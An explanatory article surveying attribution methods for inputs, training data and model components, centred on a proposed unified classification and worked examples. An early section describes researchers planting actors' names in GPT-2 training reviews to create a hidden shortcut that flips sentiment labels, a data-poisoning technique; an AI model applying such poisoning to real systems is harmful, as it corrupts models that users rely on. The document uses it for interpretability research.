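# One classification for feature, data and component attribution: perturbation, gradient and linear-approximation methods

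## Attribution scores for inputs, training examples and model components

In machine learning, attribution means scoring the possible causes of a model's output. An attribution method takes one output of a trained model, such as the label "negative" for a film review, and gives each possible cause a number called its attribution score. A positive score usually means that the cause pushed the model towards that output, and a negative score usually means that it pushed the model away from it.

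Attribution scores can be assigned to parts of the input (feature attribution), training examples (data attribution) or parts of the model (component attribution). In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use "attribution" for all three and argue that the methods mostly share techniques. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for splitting a single prediction into contributions from input features, and treats "explanation" as a broader category that also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals.

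In either usage, the scores describe the model, not the world. If a classifier relies on an actor's name, the name gets a high score, even if the actor had no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most feature scores measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that they are causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state.

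### One film review, three questions

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built a case in which the answers to all three questions are known or nearly known. They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Before training, they planted two actors' names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. They put the "Good" actor's name only in positive reviews and the "Bad" actor's name only in negative ones.

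That was enough to change the classifier's predictions. Replacing the original name with the Bad actor's cut accuracy on positive test reviews from 84% to 54%. On negative reviews, using the Good actor's name cut accuracy from 70% to 33%.

If the classifier labels a warm review "negative" and the review contains the Bad actor's name, the name is mostly responsible for the label. One of the trained models correctly classified 83% of positive reviews when they contained a random neutral name, and 64% of the same reviews when they contained the Bad actor's name.

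The training reviews with the planted name are responsible for the prediction, since nothing else in the data ties that actor to bad films. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 1% of the training set, the classifier misclassified every test review with a misleading name. Deleting one planted review would probably change very little, because the others carry the same pattern. This sort of redundancy is a problem for several of the methods that score training data.

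The third question is about attention heads, the small units that move information from one word position to another. Each layer of GPT-2 contains several. The researchers replaced the activity of single heads with activity recorded on a review with a neutral name, and measured how far the verdict shifted. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2) had the largest effect, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. When they switched off the heads that pushed hardest towards a label, the average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6.

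Planting a name is convenient because the experimenters know what a method should find. Models also learn similar shortcuts that nobody planted. Some IMDB reviews contain a numerical rating, and Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, showed that a classifier built on Google's language model BERT relied on it. When they changed the rating to 1 in positive reviews and to 10 in negative ones, the classifier's prediction flipped on 38% of their test reviews. They illustrate this reliance with a test review ending in "6/10" and an influential training review that contains "Rating 8/10".

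*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) traced which attention heads GPT-2 Small uses to complete template sentences about liking or disliking a movie. Four heads met a cut-off of 5% damage to the model's positive or negative completion. One, head 8.5, attended mainly to the second occurrence of the word "movie", where two earlier heads had already written information about the adjective and the verb. A lower cut-off gave nine heads, so which heads count as responsible depends partly on the cut-off.

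In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) argued that highlighted words may show which inputs mattered to a model without showing why. For one sentiment prediction that the model got wrong, they showed scores for both the words in the sentence and the training sentences. A positive score for a training sentence meant that they would expect the model to be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without that sentence.

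### Training runs, gradients and linear models

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. Each step feeds in a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A training run often takes many thousands of steps.

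*MAGIC* (2025), a paper on data attribution, divides the process into three steps: choosing the training data, applying a learning algorithm to them, and evaluating the resulting model. In this description, the output depends on the training set just as it depends on the input, so one can ask how the output changes when the training set does. However, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the batches are random. Training on these reviews can therefore produce a distribution of outputs, and a score for a training review has to refer to the average, to some other property of the distribution, or to one particular run.

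A gradient gives the direction in which training shifts the weights. It lists, for each number that enters a calculation, how fast the result changes when that number changes slightly. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights, but it can also be taken with respect to the input. For text, it is taken with respect to the numbers that the network first converts each word into, because a word itself can't change by a small amount.

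Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives the rates of change for all 400 words of a review, whereas deleting the words one at a time would take 400 separate evaluations. But a gradient is the slope at one point, so it describes the effect of a small change accurately and may be badly wrong about the effect of a deletion.

Attribution is easy for a linear model because the model is a weighted sum. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), the natural choices are a feature's coefficient, as a general score, or the coefficient times the feature's value, as a score for one particular input. For example, suppose a review scorer starts at 1, adds 3 for every "superb" and subtracts 2 for every "dull". A review with two "superb"s and one "dull" gets 1 + 6 − 2 = 5, and few people would dispute crediting 6 to "superb" and −2 to "dull".

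Attribution is easy when each word adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the review. But in language, and in networks trained on it, a word's effect can depend on the other words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative. Methods that score words individually assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the effect comes from the pair. An interaction is an effect of several things together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Attribution methods disagree mostly because they handle interactions differently.

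### Elements, baselines and the value function

The same terms apply to words, reviews and heads. The target is the kind of thing being studied, and an element is a single item of that kind. Zhang and colleagues write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on an input *x*, and use a different Greek letter for each target's scores.

| Target | One element | Its score | *v*(*S*), the value when only *S* is present |
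|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | word *i* of the review | φᵢ | output when only the words in *S* are visible |
| Training examples | training review *j* | ψⱼ | output of a model trained only on *S* |
| Model components | attention head *k* | γₖ | output when only the heads in *S* work normally |

The last column describes the value function. For any subset *S* of the elements, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when those elements are present and the rest are absent. A network needs a value in every slot, so an absent element is replaced by a baseline, such as a mask symbol for a word, or zero or an average for the activity of a head. An absent training example can simply be left out of training. When every element is present, *v* is the model's ordinary output, and when none are, *v* need not be zero, since a classifier still outputs a prediction for a blank review.

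Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write out such a function for each target, and the details show how much the experimenter has to choose:

- **Words.** In "The sequel truly elevated the original", the selection {1, 2, 5, 6} keeps the first two and last two words and masks "truly elevated". For film reviews, *v* is the classifier's raw score for the positive class, before any conversion into a probability.
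- **Training examples.** They train an image classifier on *S* alone and take its raw score for the chosen class on one test image, minus the highest score among the other classes.
- **Heads.** They set the output of every head outside *S* to zero, within chosen layers of a language model, and record its accuracy on a set of history exam questions. This *v* summarises behaviour over many questions, so the scores that come from it do not explain any single answer.

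The meaning of *S* varies between papers. In earlier work on SPEX, by an overlapping group of researchers, *S* is the set of masked words, the reverse of the convention in the table.

In these terms, an attribution method turns *v* into one number per element. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 existing methods that explain models through their input features in roughly this way, by how each one removes features, what behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. Most of the computation goes into the summary, because *n* elements have 2ⁿ possible selections, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a 300-word review. Evaluating them all is impossible, so practical methods evaluate a few well-chosen selections, or use gradients or fitted models to estimate the rest.

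### A toy function with three elements

Three elements have only eight selections, few enough to write down. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each equal 1 when the element is present and 0 when it is absent, and let

*v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*.

| Elements present | *v* |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| *a* | 2 |
| *b* | 0 |
| *c* | 0 |
| *a*, *b* | 2 |
| *a*, *c* | 2 |
| *b*, *c* | 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 8 |

*a*, *b* and *c* could be the words "loved", "every" and "minute". "Loved" is mildly positive by itself, "every" and "minute" are neutral alone or together, and "loved every minute" is high praise.

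In the case of training examples, *a*, *b* and *c* are three reviews that may be added to a fixed training set, and *v* is the average score that the resulting models give to one test review. Review *a* helps a little on its own, while *b* and *c* help only when all three are included. Real training sets contain somewhat similar groups. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports training images from quite different classes that jointly shape the boundary between two labels, which none of the images could do alone.

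For example, *a* could be a late attention head that reads off the verdict, and *b* and *c* could be two earlier heads that supply it with information, loosely like the arrangement around the word "movie" in GPT-2 Small. Switching off either earlier head returns the late head to its small contribution of 2, and the earlier heads have no effect when the late head is off.

In every reading, the 2 belongs to *a*. The 6 appears only when all three elements are present, and the table doesn't determine how to divide it among them. The formula is also defined for values between 0 and 1, as if a word were half present, which gradient methods need.

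### How three research communities formed

The questions about words, training data and attention heads arose in different fields, for different users. The question about words comes from explainable AI (XAI). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and the first efforts to make neural networks' decisions transparent, for debugging, to the mid-1990s. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), XAI became an organised field with a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A central aim was to let users trust a system's decisions, and a user looking at one decision would naturally ask what in the input led to it.

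Interest in training examples is older and comes from statistics. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) traces the standard tool, the influence function, to work by Hampel in 1974 and by Cook and Weisberg in 1980 on how much a statistical estimate depends on individual observations. Koh and Liang revived the tool for modern machine learning in 2017. There was a practical need for it by then because, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), training sets had become too large to check by hand, and data scraped from the web contained outliers and wrong labels. The wider movement became known as data-centric AI, which *Data-centric AI* (2023) credits mainly to a campaign by the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues to focus on data quality rather than model design.

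Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, is the youngest of the three, and researchers defined it partly in contrast to the first. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), interpretability in 2020 mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's label, and researchers had begun to doubt them. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work on circuits, small groups of connected components, from those maps.

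In 2021 the group's successors at the AI company Anthropic began studying language models, whose neurons and attention heads academics in natural language processing had already been examining for years. The newcomers often came from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. The academics accused them of rediscovering known methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers' defenders replied that detailed mechanistic accounts gave deeper insight.

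Zhang and colleagues concede that separate development gave each area its own motives and good practices. But the separation was never complete. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that by 2024 mechanistic researchers had returned to gradient-based attribution, which Olah's term was meant to exclude.

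## The proposed classification and how methods were sorted into it

In their paper on unified attribution, Zhang and colleagues claim that existing methods for scoring input features, training examples and components rely on the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they score. They predict that if researchers treat the three as one subject, ideas will move between them and work on editing, steering and regulating models will benefit. They first posted the paper in January 2025 as *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, and gave it its current title when they revised it that May.

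They start from problems that all three kinds of attribution share. Perturbation takes a lot of computation when there are many elements, scores change with the random seed, and researchers disagree about how to tell good scores from bad ones. If these problems come from shared techniques, a remedy for one target might help with the others. For instance, they suggest that efficient sampling schemes, such as one devised for valuing training data, could reduce the computation perturbation needs in general.

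### The table

Zhang and colleagues sort methods into three families: perturbation (the first four rows of the table below), gradients (the next three) and linear approximation. The table is a compact version of theirs.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | occlusion | leave-one-out | activation patching |
| Shapley-based | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
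| Other game-theoretic | Banzhaf interaction index | Data Banzhaf | – |
| Mask learning | masking models, L2X | – | subnetwork probing |
| First-order gradient | vanilla gradients | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Second-order gradient | Integrated Hessians | influence functions | – |
| Path tracing | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

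Direct perturbation means removing or replacing an input feature, training example or model component and recording the change in output. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square. Leave-one-out retrains the model without one training example. Activation patching overwrites a component's activity with activity from another run, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with GPT-2's attention heads.

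The game-theoretic methods treat elements as players in a team. An element's Shapley value is the change in *v* when it joins the elements before it, averaged over all the orders in which the elements could join. The Banzhaf value averages the same changes but gives every subset of the other elements equal weight.

Vanilla gradients are the slopes of the output with respect to the input. GradDot takes the dot product of the loss gradients of a training example and the test input, which shows whether the two would push the weights in the same direction. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at a component by the difference between its activity in two runs, which estimates the effect of activation patching with less compute. Second-order methods also use the Hessian, which describes how the slopes change. Integrated Hessians uses it to score pairs of features, and influence functions use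 it to estimate the effect of dropping a training example.

Path tracing adds up small effects along a path. Integrated Gradients sums gradients between a baseline and the actual input, and TracIn sums GradDot products over training steps. Path patching follows an effect along chosen connections between components.

Linear approximation methods fit a weighted sum that predicts the model's output, and use the weights as attribution scores. LIME predicts the output when features are masked, datamodels predict it when the model is retrained on random subsets of the data, and COAR predicts it when sets of components are ablated.

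The methods in some rows are much more alike than those in others. LIME, datamodels and COAR share a technique, since they all approximate *v*(*S*) by adding up one number for each element in *S*. The path-tracing methods have less in common. Integrated Gradients and TracIn both rely on the fact that a total change is the sum of many small ones, but path patching is a replacement experiment and needs no gradients. Zhang and colleagues call such parallels "high-level ideas, not specific algorithms".

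Gradients fall in between. Feature methods differentiate the output with respect to the input, data methods differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, and component methods differentiate with respect to internal activity. Nearly everyone who works with neural networks uses gradients, so their appearance in all three columns is fairly weak evidence that the three kinds of method are closely related.

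The number of filled cells in the table is also weak evidence of how many methods the classification covers, because Zhang and colleagues chose methods that they considered representative and that "align with the unified view". They concede that some others do not fit, including certain simulators and methods based on reinforcement learning.

### Mask learning

A mask gives each element a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the element stays, at 0 the baseline replaces it, and in between the model receives a blend of the two. Occlusion uses masks that the researcher chose in advance, while mask learning uses an optimiser to search for the best one.

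*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an early method by Fong and Vedaldi, which searches for the mask that lowers the prediction most, with penalties that keep the altered region small and smooth. Searching separately for each image is slow, so Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce a mask in a single pass. They looked for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. L2X trains a similar selector to pick the features that carry the most information about the model's output, and researchers have used it on film reviews. For components, subnetwork probing learns a mask over the model's weights to find a smaller network within the model that can still do the task.

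Mask learning usually relies on gradients, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as a perturbation method because the gradients only adjust the mask. The score is the mask value, which depends on how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. In a gradient method, the gradient is the score or is used directly to compute it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also classifies learned masks as perturbation methods.

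This is a reasonable way to sort methods, but Zhang and colleagues don't apply it consistently. If methods are sorted by the effect a score describes, rather than by how the score is computed, then attribution patching belongs with activation patching, and influence functions belong with leave-one-out.

Mask values also differ from the other scores in their family because they pick out a set of elements that works together, without dividing credit within it. In the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, suppose the search maximises *v* minus a penalty of 1 for each element kept. Keeping all three gives 8 − 3 = 5, which beats every other selection, so *a*, *b* and *c* each score 1. With a penalty of 3, keeping nothing is best and they each score 0. No penalty makes *a* alone the best choice, even though it is the only element that contributes by itself.

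### The empty cells

Three cells are empty: mask learning for training examples, second-order gradients for components, and game-theoretic values other than Shapley's for components. Zhang and colleagues regard the two component cells as promising research ideas, and later experiments have taken up some ideas of this kind. Their account of the game-theoretic row is inconsistent. In the main text they write that many such values have been used only for features, but in the appendix they describe Data Banzhaf, which applies such a value to training examples.

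Zhang and colleagues consider mask learning infeasible for data attribution. Trying a new mask over the words of a review takes one pass through a trained classifier, which stays fixed. But a mask over the training reviews changes the training set, so the classifier has to change too. The search would have to adjust one number per review while the classifier was still learning.

Yet their appendix includes a 2020 method that comes close, Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning (DVRL). It trains a predictor together with a second model that gives each training example a probability of being selected. The second model learns from a reward based on how well the predictor does on a small validation set. Zhang and colleagues describe feature masks as inclusion probabilities, so DVRL looks a lot like a mask over training data, but they list it outside the three families. One difference is that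 DVRL values examples for their effect on overall performance, so it doesn't explain any single output.

### Methods that belong in several rows

LIME hides random sets of features, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to the results. It therefore uses both perturbation and linear approximation. SHAP, in its usual form, does the same but weights the masks so that the fitted coefficients equal Shapley values if it uses every possible mask. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both overlaps. They classify SHAP by the quantity it estimates and LIME by how it makes its estimate.

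Datamodels fit the same two families, with retraining in place of masking. TRAK is even harder to place. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, TRAK first replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its weights. It then compresses the gradients by random projection, estimates each example's influence in the smaller space, and averages the results over a few trained models. Because it uses gradients, a linear approximation and some repeated training, it could fit all three families.

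Other researchers classify TRAK in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups it with datamodels under retraining-based methods, *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) lists it as gradient-based, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) treats it as retraining-free. A method can be both gradient-based and retraining-free, but it can't be both retraining-based and retraining-free unless the terms are used differently. They probably are here, because TRAK trains several models to average out randomness but does not retrain to measure the effect of removing an example.

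"Linear approximation" is also ambiguous. LIME and datamodels fit a linear model to the outputs measured after removing features or training examples, whereas TRAK approximates the network itself as linear and computes attributions from that approximation.

### What a row tells the user

A user might expect methods in the same family to estimate the same quantity. The toy function shows that they need not. With all three elements present and a baseline of zero, five methods give these scores:

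| Method | Family | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | perturbation | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | perturbation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | gradient | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP, using every mask | perturbation or linear | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both perturbation methods, but their scores differ for every element. Each matches a gradient method exactly because *v* is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, which is seldom true of real networks.

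*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result for feature attribution in general. It proved that fourteen methods all divide up the effects of single features and the effects of features acting together. The methods differ in how much of each effect they give to each feature. For example, if a score equals 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book and all three objects are present, the Shapley value credits the book with 3⅔ and occlusion credits it with 5.

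Deng and colleagues also set three conditions for a fair division: a feature's own effect goes entirely to that feature, a joint effect goes only to the features involved, and all of the joint effect is distributed. The methods that meet all three include the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and a form of DeepLIFT, which passes differences in neurons' activity back to the input. Deng and colleagues place these methods in three different families (perturbation, gradient and back-propagation), so their classification doesn't group methods by fair division, the property they care about most.

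Methods in the same family can also need different access. Among perturbation methods, masking words requires only querying the model, but removing a training review requires the data, the training code and enough computing power to train again. Patching a head requires overwriting the model's activity from inside. Gradient methods need the model's internals, and for training data they may also need repeated training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that they work better when averaged over several independently trained models, which takes a lot of computing power.

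"Shapley-based" refers to the quantity a method estimates, while "first-order gradient" refers to a way of computing a quantity. Recording the quantity and the estimator separately would remove much of the confusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits an older framework, Quantitative Input Influence, with separating the influence being measured from the estimator. Under this scheme, leave-one-out and influence functions would be listed under the same quantity, and SHAP and LIME under the same estimator.

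### Rival classifications

One established division separates model-agnostic methods, which work on any model that can be queried, from model-specific ones. Zhang and colleagues object that it does not extend to all three targets, since every method that scores components is model-specific. That is a fair objection to using it as the main division, but the distinction still helps people choose a method, especially if they can't see inside the model.

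For training data, *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* follows a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd in separating retraining-based from gradient-based methods. The main reason for the split is the amount of computation retraining requires. According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, retraining-based methods typically need tens of thousands of training runs for reliable results. The same paper divides the methods that need less computation by whether they use curvature, usually through the Hessian.

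Linear approximation is not a separate family in either scheme, or in the one that Deng and colleagues use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* discusses LIME under perturbation. Of the three proposed families, linear approximation has the weakest case for being separate, because most of its methods summarise perturbations.

The 2026 taxonomy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also groups methods into families, but it compares them by five choices: the value function, the reference (here called the baseline), the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. These choices can matter more than the family. If Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline where *a* is already present, the toy scores change from 4, 2 and 2 to 0, 3 and 3. The method stays in the same row, but its scores now explain a rise from 2 to 8 instead of from 0 to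 8. The survey concludes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share such choices. Its scheme is more precise than Zhang and colleagues' rows, but it covers only input features.

Other schemes classify methods by the user's purpose or by the evidence behind a score. The ICML 2024 tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* sorts data attribution by purpose and concentrates on predicting how a model would behave after training on reweighted data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, group methods by their source of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. They argue that each source implies a different assumption about what influence is.

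They then tested whether methods in the same group produce similar scores in practice. They ran 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models, and compared the scores each method gave the training documents. Methods in the same group agreed moderately well on the full ranking of documents. Agreement between groups was low and varied by task, but was stable across models. For these methods, then, a user can infer something about a method's scores from its group. The test left out retraining methods because they required too much computation, so it can't show whether perturbation and linear approximation are useful groups.

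Zhang and colleagues' table contains no measurements of this kind. Placing methods side by side can show that they perform the same operation on different elements, and it can reveal a combination that nobody has tried. Proofs or experiments are needed to show that methods in a row produce similar scores, or that a technique that works for words will also work for training examples.

### The case for keeping the fields apart

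Zhang and colleagues also discuss the view that the three fields should continue to develop separately. Each has alternatives outside attribution. Feature scores can be compared with models built to be interpretable, data scores with other ways of choosing a small training set, and component scores with methods for pruning a network. A classification that groups all attribution together may draw attention away from those comparisons, which could matter more to someone who just wants a smaller training set.

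They reply that unification is possible and can inspire new research. This doesn't really answer the objection, since a common framework may be possible and still be less useful than specialised work. They also don't treat unified and specialised work as mutually exclusive. Zhang and Lakkaraju co-wrote *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which covers training data alone.

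Saphra and Wiegreffe raise a different challenge by identifying four uses of the word "mechanistic". Two are technical. The strict one covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, and the loose one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural. One refers to work by the community that formed around mechanistic interpretability, and the other to interpretability research as a whole.

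These differences affect whether a component score counts as mechanistic. Some researchers want mechanistic work to trace a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, a ranking of attention heads is only a first step, even if every score comes from a careful patching experiment. The label can also depend on which community the researchers belong to. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper Nanda credited with the technique, which had used patching to edit a model.

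Zhang and colleagues take Saphra and Wiegreffe's history as support for their own position, because the communities differ more in their definitions and commitments than in their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe end by urging researchers to connect, but the two communities they describe already studied the same subject, language models, and shared many methods. Their history is a good argument for bringing those two communities together, but a much weaker one for including researchers who score training data.

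## Direct removal and what it means for each target

The simplest way to score an element is direct perturbation: take it away while all the others stay, and see how much the output changes. If *N* is the full set of elements, the leave-one-out score of element *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

The subtraction is easy for all three targets, but "without *i*" is difficult to define because someone has to choose what replaces a missing pixel or attention head.

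### Occlusion and RISE

To test whether an image classifier was locating objects or just using their surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each image and made a heat map of the correct class's probability at every position. In one photo, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball was still visible.

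The size of the square affects the map. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once instead of one:

1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones.
2. Enlarge the grid with smooth edges, and crop it to the size of the image at a random offset. This is the mask.
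3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some regions, and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks, and score each pixel by the average probability when that pixel was visible.

The masks use a coarse grid because masking pixels independently can make the classifier's confidence vary sharply, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. For a photo of sheep in which the classifier also detected a cow, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

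A RISE score is an average with nothing subtracted, so a pixel that has no effect still gets a positive score, equal to the average over all masks. Only the differences between pixels are informative. *Explaining by Removing* notes that the Banzhaf value is closely related but also subtracts the average when the feature is hidden.

### What replaces a missing feature

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee) separates three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion sets pixels to a constant, measures one prediction, and removes one region at a time. A permutation test also removes one feature at a time, but fills in values from other examples and measures the loss over a whole dataset.

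They list fourteen ways of removing a feature. These are the main options, with *x*_S for the features that stay:

| Replacement | Value of the model without the other features |
|---|---|
| Fixed value, such as grey or zero | *f*(*x*_S, fixed value) |
| Marginal average | average of *f* with the missing features drawn from the data, ignoring *x*_S |
| Conditional average | average of *f* with the missing features drawn from cases that match *x*_S |
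| Separate model | output of a new model trained only on the features in *S* |

Replacing a feature with a fixed value takes little compute, but it can add new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photo on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. Blurring avoids hard edges but removes less information, since a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain.

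For text, the usual fixed value is a mask symbol. This works better if the training data contained the symbol, because the model can learn that it means "missing". BERT's original training used a mask symbol, but GPT-2 doesn't have one.

The two averages can give completely different results. Suppose a review mentions "San Francisco" and we remove "San". A marginal average replaces it with words from anywhere in the data, producing phrases such as "very Francisco" and "the Francisco", so it tests the model on text that nobody writes. A conditional average puts "San" back almost every time, so the output barely changes and "San" scores about zero, even if the model's output depends on that word and not on "Francisco".

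Covert et al. argue that only the conditional average is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it to measure how much information a word adds. The marginal average seems better for finding out which words the model uses, even though it produces odd sentences. The conditional average is also hard to compute.

Training a separate model without the feature avoids artificial inputs, but the new model may learn to use other features instead. Its predictions are then weak evidence of how the original model works.

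### Leaving out a training example

Leave-one-out has a long history in statistics. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how much one observation affects a linear regression, now known as Cook's distance:

*D*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*ŷ*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (*p s*²).

Here *ŷ*ⱼ is the prediction for observation *j*, *ŷ*ⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction after refitting without observation *i*, *p* is the number of coefficients, and *s*² is the estimated variance of the errors. Cook's distance adds up squared changes over all predictions, so it doesn't show the direction of the changes or the effect on any particular output. For linear regression, we can compute every *D*ᵢ algebraically from a single fit.

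Neural networks have no such formula. The direct method is to train on all the reviews, record the output for a test review, delete one training review, train again from the start, and take the difference between the two outputs. Doing this for every training review requires a separate retraining for each one.

Here the review is actually deleted from the training data, so there is no baseline to choose. But the experimenter must still decide whether to fix the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the batches. With a fixed seed, the score describes a single run, and deleting a review still shifts later reviews into different batches unless the experimenter leaves its place empty. With fresh seeds, the score is a difference between two averages over runs. It may take many runs to detect because one review usually affects the result less than the seed does.

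The choice affects whether identical reviews get equal scores. Two copies of a review must score the same when scores are averaged over seeds, since nothing distinguishes them, but their scores can differ in a single run because they enter training at different steps. Zhang and colleagues count equal scores for duplicates as a limitation of leave-one-out. It does seem to be a limitation for someone tracing a particular run, but someone deciding what to pay for two identical reviews would presumably want equal scores.

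### When the later data would change too

Leave-one-out retraining assumes that deleting one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. This is true of a fixed collection of film reviews, but not when a model's behaviour determines what data it gets next, as in reinforcement learning, which is part of how companies train language models.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Let *p* be the probability that it picks machine 1. When machine 1 pays a reward *R*, the log-odds of *p* rise by *ηwR*/*p*, where *η* is the learning rate and *w* is the round's weight, normally 1. Setting *w* to 0 for one round removes what the learner learned from that round.

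For example, let *p* start at 0.5 and *η* be 0.5, and suppose machine 1 always pays 1 and machine 2 never pays. The learner picks machine 1 twice, so *p* rises to 0.73 and then to 0.84. There are two ways to measure the contribution of the first round:

- **Replay** keeps the second round as it happened. Without the first update, *p* ends at 0.73, so the first round contributed 0.11.
- **Recollection** lets the altered learner choose again. It now picks machine 2 half the time and learns nothing from it. On average *p* ends at about 0.62, compared with 0.81 for the unaltered learner, so the first round contributed about 0.2.

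Rege proves that replay results, however many, cannot in general determine the recollection effect, and constructs a case in which the two have opposite signs. Replay results determine the effect only in special cases, for instance when the learner affects future data only through its choice of action and the probabilities of those choices are known.

Rege therefore specifies an attribution score for such systems along three axes. The first is the unit, which could be an item in a dataset or a single occurrence of it during training. The second is whether later data stays frozen, changes for a short period, or changes completely. The third is the quantity to explain, such as the final model or an intermediate checkpoint. Two papers can both claim to measure "influence" and differ on all three axes.

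### Activation patching

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs to find the internal states that GPT-2 XL needs to recall a fact:

1. **Clean run.** They give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal activations. Let *P* be the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer. The probability falls to *P*\*.
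3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but overwrite one state, at one layer and word position, with its clean value. The later layers then recompute as usual, and the probability becomes *P*ᵣ.

The total effect of the noise is *P* − *P*\*, and the indirect effect of the state is *P*\*ᵣ − *P*\*. Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. The indirect effects of different states aren't separate shares of the total, because a state at layer 15 already contains the results of earlier layers.

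*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to a newer type of language model and finds that the indirect effect of the layer-15 state is about 47% of the total effect.

Noise has become a less popular form of corruption. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to find the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting with a second prompt instead. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with language. A component that does the same thing for both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model can't answer without it.

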